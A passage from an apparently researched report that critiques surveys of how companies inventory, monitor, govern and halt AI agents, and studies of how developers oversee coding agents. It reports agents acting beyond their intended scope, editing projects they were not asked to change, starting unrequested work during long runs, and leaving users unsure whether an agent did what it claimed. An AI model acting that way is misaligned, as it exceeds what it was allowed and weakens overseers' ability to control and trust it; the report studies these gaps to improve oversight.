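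Other surveys asked more directly about inventories of agents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security software. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 47% of these leaders lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. Rubrik, another security company, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, and 23% claimed full visibility of the agents in their systems. Rubrik itself considers this figure too high, according to Security MEA's *Agentic AI Surge Exposes Growing Security Gaps*.

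Inventories also become inaccurate when companies don't fully retire agents they have stopped using. Only 21% of the Alliance's respondents had a formal process for retiring an agent, and 19% were highly confident that they retired agents completely. In EMA's survey, companies had paused indefinitely or ended about 30% of their agent pilots. Many of these agents kept their logins and access to live systems, so they can still act on live data after the team that monitored them has moved to other work.

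### How closely companies watch the agents they know about

Cisco, which owns the monitoring company Splunk, published the largest of these surveys in October 2026. Splunk's *State of Observability 2026* (2026) draws on responses from 2,050 people who run or build IT systems, the staff most likely to do the monitoring. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* that 38% of them worked in organisations that had not clearly defined who is responsible for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main difficulty in observing AI was that the job belonged to another team. It may be that nobody monitors the AI, or that the other team does it well and the respondent can't see the results.

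Splunk also found that 85% of respondents thought it important to have visibility into hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), while 58% believed their organisation could monitor for them effectively. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, but 56% cannot measure the quality of the agents' output.

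NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, surveyed 164 security and data leaders in August and September 2025 at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A chart in its report, *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, shows that 42% had activity monitoring for agents in place, but the executive summary gives 65%. The summary also states that 72% of companies had implemented agents or were scaling them up, whereas the adoption chart shows 14% with agents in production, 40% with pilots and 46% that had not started. The charts are more trustworthy than the summary because they include the question and the number of respondents. The adoption chart also affects how the 42% should be read, since nearly half of the respondents had no agents to monitor.

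In the Alliance's January survey, 59% described their monitoring as largely periodic, meaning they mostly did not watch agents as they worked. If the invented shop reviewed its refund agent once a week, the agent could repeat an error for up to seven days. When an agent exceeded its scope, 38% of respondents required a person to approve the action, 24% required only a log entry, and 11% blocked the action automatically.

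In EMA's survey, 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete audit trail of a given agent's activity over the previous 30 days. This question is better than most in these surveys because it specifies a task, an agent and a period, so respondents can answer it from experience. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026) reports that only 12.5% of respondents to a survey by Salt Security, another vendor, fully tracked their agents' actions. That is a more demanding standard, since a firm may be able to produce a trail for one known agent without tracking every action by all of them.

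In Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 58% of respondents reported taking five hours or longer to detect and respond to an agent-related incident. The invented shop pays 2,000 refunds a day, so it would pay about 400 in five hours. The Alliance polled 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025 for Zenity, which sells security software for agents. In EMA's survey, 54.5% of firms needed hours and manual work to detect and contain an out-of-scope action, while 32.2% could do so automatically within minutes.

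The results are similar, but neither gives the detection time alone, because both questions combine noticing a problem with dealing with it. A firm that learns of an error in two minutes and spends six hours finding someone with authority to stop the agent gives the same answer as one that notices nothing for six hours, though the two need different remedies. Such figures also leave out incidents that nobody has noticed yet, including those that take longest to detect. A survey taken during the 60-day silent failure in Wu's study would have missed it.

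### Why incident rates run from 20% to 88%

Six of the surveys asked whether an agent had caused an incident or something close to one.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What counted | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | 164 security and data leaders | A security incident related to AI agents | 19.5% |
| Cequence | 202 technology and security leaders | An out-of-scope action with measurable impact | 29% |
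| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology leaders | An "experienced or suspected" security or privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| AvePoint | 750 data, security and AI managers | Any of seven types of breach in the past 12 months | 88.4% |

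Differences in definition help explain this order. Gravitee's question covered suspected as well as confirmed incidents, so a security manager who only suspected that an agent had leaked a file could truthfully answer yes. The growing use of agents cannot explain the order, because the earliest figure is the highest. Gravitee's 88% dates from December 2025, a month before Token Security's 65% and several months before Cequence published its 29%.

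EMA's survey for Cequence shows how much depends on this choice, because it separated harm from near misses. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of firms. At 29% of firms this had a measurable impact, while the other 36% caught the problem before it did material damage. A headline could accurately quote either 29% or 65%, but only the 29% fits the definition of an incident as an event in which an agent's action caused harm. The near misses are also useful evidence, since they show that agents did unwanted things and were stopped in time.

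AvePoint's 88.4% is the share of respondents who said their organisation had experienced at least one of seven listed kinds of breach. Half of respondents (50.1%) reported that agents had improperly exposed or kept sensitive data, and 49.6% reported that malicious or untrusted input had manipulated an agent. The list also included poor logging that had hindered an investigation, which is a weakness in the firm's records rather than a breach in the usual sense.

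Long lists raise the share of firms that mark at least one item, even if each item is uncommon. If a firm had a one-in-four chance of marking each of seven items independently, it would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.75^7) of marking at least one. Real answers are not independent, because a firm with one problem often has others, so this calculation shows only the direction of the effect. AvePoint's 88.4% also does not confirm Gravitee's 88%, because the two sponsors counted different things and got similar numbers by coincidence.

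The choice of respondents matters as much. NeuralTrust found the lowest incident rate partly because 46% of its respondents had not started using agents and so had little chance of an incident. If all 32 firms with an incident came from the 54% that had at least a pilot, the rate in that group was about 36%, higher than the 29% in EMA's survey. EMA's sample had far more exposure because, as Cequence explains, it included only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents.

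The Cloud Security Alliance ran its two surveys online, a few months apart, with similar numbers of IT and security professionals. One found an incident rate of 47% and the other 65%. Random samples of this size would almost never differ this much by chance. Agents may have spread between the surveys, and the Alliance may have reached a different mix of companies. The wording also changed. The survey for Zenity asked about *security* incidents, while the one for Token Security covered agent-related incidents in general, which could include an agent breaking a business process without any breach of security.

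The severity figures in Token Security's survey are also open to doubt. According to the Alliance's press release, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, presumably as shares of the firms that had an incident. No respondent reported an incident without material business impact. Some 270 firms had incidents, and it is hard to believe that none of those incidents was trivial, particularly as near misses outnumbered harmful events in EMA's survey. Perhaps respondents reported only the events they remembered as serious, or the list of answers left little room for harmless ones.

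Firms that report no incidents may have missed some. In EMA's survey, just over a third of firms reported no known out-of-scope action by an agent, and 1% were unsure whether one had occurred, according to TechInformed. Yet 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. Many of those firms should have been unsure, because a firm can't rule out errors by an agent missing from its inventory. Better monitoring could raise a firm's reported incidents for a time, even as it reduces the damage, which is one reason it is hard to compare incident rates at monitored and unmonitored firms.

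Whether a firm reports an incident also depends on how many agents it runs. Gravitee's two surveys found averages of roughly 37 and 84 agents per firm. Suppose every agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year. A firm with 37 agents then has about a 31% chance of at least one incident, and a firm with 84 has about a 57% chance. The share of firms with incidents could therefore nearly double without any agent becoming more dangerous. Only a count of incidents per agent, or preferably per thousand tasks, could show whether agents were getting safer, and none of these rates is calculated that way.

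### How permissions and confidence become headlines

The Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity asked how often agents exceed their intended permissions. It found that 53% of respondents answered "occasionally" or "sometimes" and 8% answered "never". The remaining 39% may have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know". In the Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), Zenity's chief executive describes such violations as "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently by counting everyone who didn't answer "never". The 53% supports a milder claim, that agents at about half of the firms overstep now and then.

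The meaning of "overstepping" is also unclear. If the shop's payment system lets the refund agent pay any sum, and the manager intended only refunds below £50, a £60 refund exceeds what the manager intended but not what the agent is permitted to do. The software worked as configured, and the mistake was giving the agent too much access.

EMA's survey suggests that such mismatches are common. While 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. At least 61% were therefore confident without applying the principle. Firms could keep access at the right level in other ways, such as regular reviews, but Cequence adds that many firms review permissions rarely or never.

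In AvePoint's survey, more than four in five respondents were very or extremely confident that their organisation could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the "very confident" and 62% of the "extremely confident" had experienced at least one AI-related case of unauthorised access in the past year, so a manager's confidence is a poor substitute for checking. AvePoint goes further and suggests that confidence may itself be a sign of risk. If anything, its figures suggest the opposite, since incidents were less common in the most confident group. To test the idea, AvePoint would need to compare both groups with respondents who lacked confidence.

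### What sponsors can influence

Every sponsor in the table sells a product for the problem its survey describes. A sponsor can affect the results without inventing answers, by influencing which questions are asked, who is surveyed and which numbers go into the headline. Token Security and Zenity each financed their survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts. The Alliance's staff then analysed the answers, which limits the sponsor's influence on the analysis but can't remove the bias from a question that encourages people to answer yes.

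Gravitee's chief executive, Rory Blundell, told CSO Online that the survey began with the hypothesis that governance had not caught up with the use of agents, and that the research "validates that". It is normal to start with a hypothesis, but a sceptical researcher would also look for evidence against it, for example by asking what share of unmonitored agents can do any harm. Gravitee announced its later figure of 7.2 million agents when it launched a product for managing them.

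Commercial interest cannot explain all of the variation in incident rates, because NeuralTrust has the same incentive as the others and reported the lowest rate. It still presented that rate as a warning, calling it "the calm before acceleration". Some sponsors also reported benefits from agents. In Splunk's survey, 86% of respondents said AI had helped them detect IT or security problems faster, although Splunk sells AI features for that purpose and so has reason to publicise the result.

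Security managers who want a larger budget may exaggerate the problem, while those who fear blame may hide a breach, even in an anonymous survey. Nobody knows which tendency is stronger, and a larger sample wouldn't remove either bias. If Gravitee had drawn its 750 respondents at random, its results would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. But a margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled. It doesn't correct for a sample that over-represents companies interested in agents or for a question that mixes facts with suspicions.

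### Findings that hold up

The best-supported finding is that many companies lack a complete list of their agents. In separate surveys for different sponsors, respondents answered differently worded questions and reported discoveries of unknown agents, unreliable inventories and partial visibility. In the survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents also reported that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner, and the most common answer was between 26% and 50%. The exact share of companies without a complete list remains uncertain, but the problem could be rare among large firms that use agents only if the survey samples were very unusual.

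The evidence for partial monitoring is nearly as good. Even without Gravitee's figure, EMA's question about audit trails and the Alliance's finding on periodic checks suggest that firms keep incomplete records or read them late. Firms do take some precautions, however. In the Alliance's January survey, 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and required human review of riskier ones, which is sensible if the firm judges the risks correctly. Two-thirds reported clear limits on what agents may do. AvePoint found that 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents, by about six months on average, because of concerns about data security or data management.

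EMA's 29% is the most useful figure on incidents, because it counts only those with measurable impact and comes from large firms that were at least evaluating agents. It still depends on what 202 people remembered and considered measurable, but it suggests that a substantial minority of such firms have had an agent cause an incident of this kind. The figures near 90% support a much weaker claim, because they count managers who experienced or only suspected a problem of some kind.

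## Surveys of deployment speed and governance maturity

Surveys of managers suggest that nearly all large companies have a written AI policy, but only about one in five has mature governance for its agents. Several of these surveys were run by consulting firms that sell advice on the problem, so they have an incentive to exaggerate it, much like the software vendors behind the surveys of monitoring. The results are fairly good evidence that governance lags behind deployment, but weak evidence that the lag is growing, because pollsters have rarely asked similar companies the same question twice.

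### Three ways to measure maturity

Governance maturity is how far a company's rules, owners and controls work in practice. The easiest way to measure it is to ask managers to rate their own company. Amy Clarke, who is responsible for the invented shop's refund agent, might well call its governance mature, because the agent has an owner, a £50 limit and a daily check. But if Clarke doesn't know that the marketing team has connected its own assistant to the payment system, her rating covers only part of what the shop runs.

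Ratings also depend on who gives them. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of 292 executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. According to the news site Dataconomy, 95% of 235 senior security leaders in a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of agents. Okta and Saviynt both sell software for managing access rights, so commercial interest doesn't explain the difference. The questions differ somewhat, since containing misuse is harder than detecting it. But the executives included chief executives and vice-presidents, who may know less about the controls than security leaders do.

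A checklist of specific controls leaves less to judgement. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) used one in its first Trust in Agentic AI survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, of 1,754 senior business and government leaders. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 6% had what EY calls an "agentic chain of control", meaning monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. Single controls were far more common; 52%, for example, had real-time oversight of most or all agents.

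A survey that counts only companies with every control on a list can produce a very low figure even when most companies have most of the controls. Suppose a list has ten controls, and three-quarters of companies have each one, independently of the others. Only about 6% of companies (0.75^10) would then have all ten. In practice, companies with one control tend to have others too, which would raise the figure, but it would still depend heavily on the length of the list.

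A ticked item on the list also shows only that a control exists, and the executives who complete the list may not know which controls a risk requires. When EY (2025) asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

The third method combines many answers into a score. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) rated about 500 organisations on four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive and proactive programme, in five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls on agents. An average over such areas can hide the most important weakness. If the shop reached level 3 in the first four areas and level 1 in controls on agents, it would average 2.6, which is above the sample's average, even though it would have hardly any control over its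 refunds.

Pollsters can also ask managers to predict the result of an outside test. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), 78% of 950 senior leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. These answers are still self-ratings, but managers may answer more carefully because an auditor could prove them wrong.

### Few companies call their governance mature

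For a January 2026 report, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21% said that their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear limits on which decisions an agent may make without approval, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails of the full chain of an agent's actions. If some respondents applied a looser standard, fewer than 21% would meet this one.

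In the same survey, 74% of respondents expected their companies to use agents at least "moderately" by 2027. This figure is a forecast of use, while the 21% describes governance at the time of the survey, which companies may improve in the meantime. The difference between the two therefore doesn't show how many companies will soon run agents without adequate governance. Forecasts of this kind can also be well off. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of respondents who had expected AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share who reported a decline a year later.

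Not all of the remaining 79% run agents without mature governance. About a quarter of the sample did not expect even moderate use of agents by 2027, and many of those companies may have little to govern yet.

McKinsey's results are similar. The average score across all areas was 2.3 in its survey of December 2025 and January 2026, up from 2.0 a year earlier. About 30% of organisations reached level 3 or higher in controls on agents, and about the same share did so in strategy and in general governance. Organisations with a clear owner for responsible AI averaged 2.6, and those without one averaged 1.8. That difference may be partly circular, because having an owner probably raises a company's score.

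Only about 8% of McKinsey's respondents reported an AI-related incident, the same as the year before. The lowest rate in the surveys of agent incidents is much higher, about 20%, even though McKinsey asked about AI of every kind. Its respondents may have counted only more serious events as incidents. McKinsey adds that almost 60% of those with incidents had "satisfactory or negative" views of their organisation's response, and treats this as a sign of poor preparation. That group was only about 24 organisations, and some of them were satisfied.

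### Policies without practice

A survey that EY (2026) published in September shows most clearly how a company can have a policy and still not govern its agents. The respondents were 202 senior AI decision-makers at listed US companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, a summary by an adviser on AI governance, gives these results:

- 98% had a formal AI governance policy.
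- 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems.
- 47% acknowledged that their company had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.
- 36% had already had an AI incident with material negative effects.

The Compliance Week news story *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports the 47% figure.

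The first two results imply that at least 24% of the sample, or about 48 companies, had a policy but no means of detecting unauthorised agents, even if every company without a policy also lacked one. Such a company can forbid employees to connect their own agents to the payment system, but it can't tell whether they obey.

A policy may also predate agents. According to EconoTimes, 91% of the companies used agents, and 49% of those had not adapted their governance framework for agents. Rules written for chatbots might restrict which customer data employees can type in but not cover who may authorize an agent to pay refunds. Of the companies with agents, 85% had some systems that worked without real-time human involvement.

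The 26% is probably too low, since a company can believe it would detect an unauthorised agent until it misses one. In the survey of security leaders that Dataconomy describes, 92% lacked full visibility into the identities their AI systems use. Full visibility is a stricter standard than being able to detect an unauthorised agent, so the real share of companies that can't detect one may lie anywhere between the two figures.

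The 47% figure is hard to interpret for different reasons. It counts a company that skipped one review years ago the same as one that skips them every month. It could also rise simply because more companies introduce reviews, since only a company with a governance process can bypass it. Still, respondents are less likely to have exaggerated, because what they admitted reflects badly on their employers.

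Neely reports that formal reviews found problems at what appears to be 92% of the companies that held them, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This suggests that companies lose something by skipping reviews. But a company that holds many reviews has many chances to find a problem, so the share of individual reviews that found one may be lower. Companies may also choose their riskiest projects for review, in which case unreviewed projects would have fewer problems.

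To connect skipped reviews with harm, EY would have to compare incident rates at companies that had bypassed governance and companies that had not.

### Companies that deploy at speed

How many managers say they put speed before safety depends a great deal on how the question is asked. EY (2026) polled 500 leaders in the US technology industry in February 2026, and 85% said their organisation prioritised speed to market and dealt with regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolved. The only other option was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few companies in any industry would claim. Managers who wanted thorough but not exhaustive checks had no suitable answer.

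In a survey for the consulting firm Avanade, the research firm Vanson Bourne got a different result from 3,600 decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 45% ranked strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% ranked deploying AI as quickly as possible among theirs. The respondents were business managers across seven sectors, so the different result may partly reflect a real difference between their priorities and those of technology leaders.

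Of the Avanade respondents, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. A review can be both slow and poor at finding problems. Slow approval may even weaken control by leading employees to bypass it. When Okta asked employees why they used unapproved AI tools, 57% said the approval process was too slow or difficult.

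Of the companies that had deployed or scaled up AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and a quarter reported a loss of visibility, control or agent permissions. Pogorelec gives no figures for slower companies, so it is unclear whether these problems are more common when companies move fast. Managers may also be more likely to remember a project as rushed if it went wrong.

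EY's survey with Oxford Economics compares organisations by their controls, not by their deployment speed. Among organisations that had seen an agent act incorrectly, 77% of those with the full chain of control had prevented every such action from taking effect, against 62% of the others. The group with full controls had about 105 members, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 15 percentage points. However, careful organisations may also give their agents easier tasks. The survey shows an association and can't establish that the controls were the cause, as EconoTimes notes about the savings these organisations reported.

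Of the organisations with full controls, 54% were willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior human approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Better governance may therefore lead a company to give its agents more power, which would offset some of the reduction in risk.

In the same survey, 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* seems to contradict this, reporting that 95% of organisations do not permit fully autonomous, high-stakes decisions without human review. The findings may be compatible if a decision can be material without being high-stakes, or if a person reviews it afterwards.

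### How quickly a company could stop an AI system

In February 2026, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, asked 681 such professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. 59% did not know, and 21% said within half an hour.

The survey answers don't support ISACA's suggestion that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations. A respondent who doesn't know how long it would take to stop one may work for a company that could do it in one minute. Of the 41% who didn't answer "don't know", about half said that half an hour would be enough. It is still a problem that the others don't know, because their companies might call them in an emergency.

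Senior leaders were more optimistic in EY's survey with Oxford Economics, where 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. Both results could be accurate, because revoking one agent's login is easier than shutting down an AI system that other software depends on. A company can test its ability to stop an agent by running a drill, but few seem to have done so. CPA Practice Advisor reports that only one in five organisations in Grant Thornton's survey had tested a response plan for AI failures.

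Companies also need to decide who can halt a project. In EY's poll of technology leaders, half of the organisations let their heads of AI governance or ethics halt a high-priority project on their own authority if it failed safety and ethical standards. Another 42% required the board or chief executive to intervene or approve.

### Is the gap growing?

The gap could grow either in the share of agents that companies leave ungoverned or in the number. The number can rise even while the share falls, if companies add agents fast enough. For example, a company that monitors half of 37 agents, the average in Gravitee's first survey, leaves about 18 unmonitored. With 84 agents, the average in the second, it would have to monitor about 78% of them to keep that number at 18.

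In an IBM survey cited in EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026), 77% of technology executives said AI adoption had outpaced governance. In an EY poll, 78% of technology leaders said adoption was outpacing their ability to manage the risks. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, said the gap is growing.

These answers are impressions at a single moment. A manager whose company's governance has always been six months behind deployment could give the same answer as one whose company falls further behind every quarter. To measure a trend, a pollster would have to ask similar companies the same questions about both use and governance at two dates. Three surveys partly meet this standard. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes one of them, by the technology news site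 VentureBeat.

| Source | Earlier figure | Later figure | Like with like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Average maturity score of 2.0 (2025) | 2.3 (2026) | Nearly, but the later score includes a new area |
| Okta | 10% had a strategy for non-human identities (2025) | 53% had a strategy for AI deployment (2026) | No, these are different questions |
| Plumb | 75% allowed or planned production changes without human review (July 2026) | 56% (August 2026) | Same measure, but separate groups of volunteers |

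The rise in McKinsey's score is the best of these comparisons, and it points to better governance. The new area, controls on agents, probably lowered the 2026 average because companies did relatively badly on it. If all five areas count equally and companies averaged 2.0 on agents, the four original areas averaged about 2.4, a rise of about 0.4. But because there is no 2025 score for controls on agents, the comparison can't show whether companies have become better at governing agents. It also can't show whether governance improved faster than deployment grew, since the two have no common scale.

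The 10% and 53% figures measure different things, although Okta describes the rise as significant progress. The first counts those with a well-developed strategy for managing non-human identities (the accounts that programs use to log in), while the second counts those with an established strategy guiding AI deployment, which might not cover logins at all. Okta's figures on use are also a poor measure of growth. In 2025, 91% of organisations used agents, and in 2026, 92% of executives reported moderate or widespread use. These percentages are already so high that they could hardly rise even if each company used ten times as many agents.

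VentureBeat's figures suggest that companies became more cautious within a month. Among organisations with autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live code or systems based on automated tests alone, or were building towards that within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Companies had some reason for caution. Of the August respondents whose organisations test AI before release, 61% reported at least one agent or other AI feature that had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year.

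The fall may still come partly from a change in who answered. In August, 53% of the 140 respondents had the final say on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell among these buyers, from 88% to 61%, so the different mix can't fully explain it. But reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tool rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is unlikely that so many companies adopted it in a few weeks. The July and August respondents probably differed in other ways too.

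Even if the fall is real, it reflects what companies delegate to agents, not how well they monitor them. The 56% also combines the 32% that already allowed such changes with the 24% that were still building towards them, so part of the fall may reflect changed plans. A company that postpones a risky use of agents narrows the gap between deployment and governance, but it does not govern its existing agents any better.

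Reports of delays also count against the idea that companies simply rush ahead. Osterman found that most organisations had postponed deployments. EconoTimes cites a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI initiative. The 96% would count a company with a single minor complication, and there is no earlier figure to show whether delays are becoming more common. It is also compatible with the 47% of companies that had bypassed governance, since a company can delay one agent and skip the review of another to meet a deadline.

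## Studies of how working agents are watched

People who build and use agents can describe oversight in more detail than executives can. In 2025, most deployed agents took a few steps and then handed over to a person, who was more likely to check the result than to watch the agent work. Since then, some agents have begun to run for much longer, and experienced users approve fewer actions individually.

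### Short tasks with a person at the end

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in use and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Every survey question was optional and the main analysis covers only 86 systems, so their best-known results come from far fewer than 306 answers. Based on 60 responses, they found that 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five.

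Another widely quoted figure, that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, comes from a question that only 31 respondents answered. They could choose several methods, and 52% chose a second language model that judges the output. The 74% therefore counts every team that used human checks, including any that relied mainly on another method. It also includes checks during development, so it doesn't measure monitoring in live use.

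Pan and colleagues found respondents through professional networks, an online course and events about agents, so the samples weren't random. Even random samples of the same sizes would have margins of error of about 12 percentage points for the 68% and 15 for the 74%. The researchers advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

In the interviews, teams explained why they keep tasks short. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the order of the main steps in advance. One team's insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Six teams gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnoses faults in live software and proposes repairs for an engineer to carry out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach live systems. These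 teams accepted less capable agents in return for more control.

Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review the output. Some teams had an expert check the answers that the judge scored as doubtful, along with a random sample of those it scored as sound. The random sample can reveal wrong answers that the judge missed. Wu cites research in which strong models agreed with human preferences between answers more than 80% of the time, but a model that can pick the better-written answer may still miss a payment to the wrong account.

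### What a step limit can replace

The hypothetical refund agent would stay within a ten-step limit. It makes four tool calls and issues the refund on the third, which is the sixth step if model calls also count.

A step limit restricts how far an agent can go wrong within one task. It prevents harm only if a person checks the work before a harmful action takes effect, as when an agent has read-only access or drafts a refund for a clerk to send. The clerk also needs to see both account numbers.

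Even when tasks are short, there may be too many to check. A clerk who spent 30 seconds checking each of the shop's 2,000 daily refunds would need nearly 17 hours. Checking every finished task suits an agent that prepares a few dozen insurance files much better than one that answers thousands of customers.

Some errors also show up only after the task ends. Pan and colleagues report that AI agents used in insurance get feedback only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients. When a task is short, a person may not need to watch each step, but the company still needs a record to check when the consequences appear.

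### How developers watch their coding agents

The most direct evidence that short tasks replace monitoring comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent and reviewed the finished work, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never looked at its recorded reasoning unless prompted, and the others skimmed it.

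The researchers suggest that this was possible because the developers split their work into small pieces. The agent finished each piece quickly, and its mistakes were easier to find afterwards. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare developers who assigned small tasks with those who assigned large ones.

Reviewing finished work has weaknesses of its own. Some developers took the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. When they asked for a correction, they had to review everything again because the agent might have changed other parts too. How carefully developers reviewed the work depended on the stakes. One approved each line of code that would join a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

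For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on oversight. Respondents could choose more than one approach.

| How practitioners oversee agents | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
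| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Most participants (70.1%) paid more attention when the work was important or risky, and the same person may ignore a routine task. This is a sensible way to divide limited attention, but deadlines can override it. One interviewee, with three hours left to deliver, planned to test whether the result worked and ship it without reading any of it.

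Requiring people to approve an agent's actions doesn't guarantee that they review them carefully. About a fifth of respondents approved requests by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests could be harmless. But they also describe an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and a person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

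Of the 115 practitioners who responded, 73.0% believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, yet 62.6% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed, so at least 41 people gave both answers. Lasting records or audit logs were wanted by 57.9% of the 107.

One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had permission to edit all of them, so a permission check could not have caught the extra changes, but a log of changed files would have shown them at once.

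### Longer runs and fewer approvals

The interviews by Pan and Dhanorkar and their colleagues date from 2025, when long runs were rarer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and that changed little over several months. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and the new users set different tasks.

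Evidence from later in 2026 is less systematic. In a later study with data up to April, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. *Working at the frontier*, a customer story that Anthropic published to promote its model Claude Fable 5, describes Cognition's coding agent Devin, which is designed to run for hours. Without being asked, Devin can now pick up a problem from a company's chat channel or investigate a fault in a live system. Silas Alberti of Cognition expects 90% of agent sessions to start without a request in a year or two. His company sells Devin, so his forecast deserves caution, but people are unlikely to be watching tasks they didn't start.

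Users also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

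This is one reasonable reading of the data, but experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more help. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption shows that someone was watching at that moment, but not whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns.

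Fewer interventions can also be a sign of better agents. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude itself classified which tasks were successful, so an independent check would make the evidence more convincing.

Agents can also stop and ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the model treats a situation as uncertain. The refund agent in the invented example had two customers in its search results and did not ask for clarification.

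A run's length may also become a less useful warning sign if hour-long runs become normal. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues became suspicious when a run took unusually long, and one had seen agents start doing unrequested things after 30 minutes to an hour.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer chains of work. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, and approve fewer actions once an agent has proved reliable. The refund agent, for example, could wait for a human decision before paying any account other than the complainant's.

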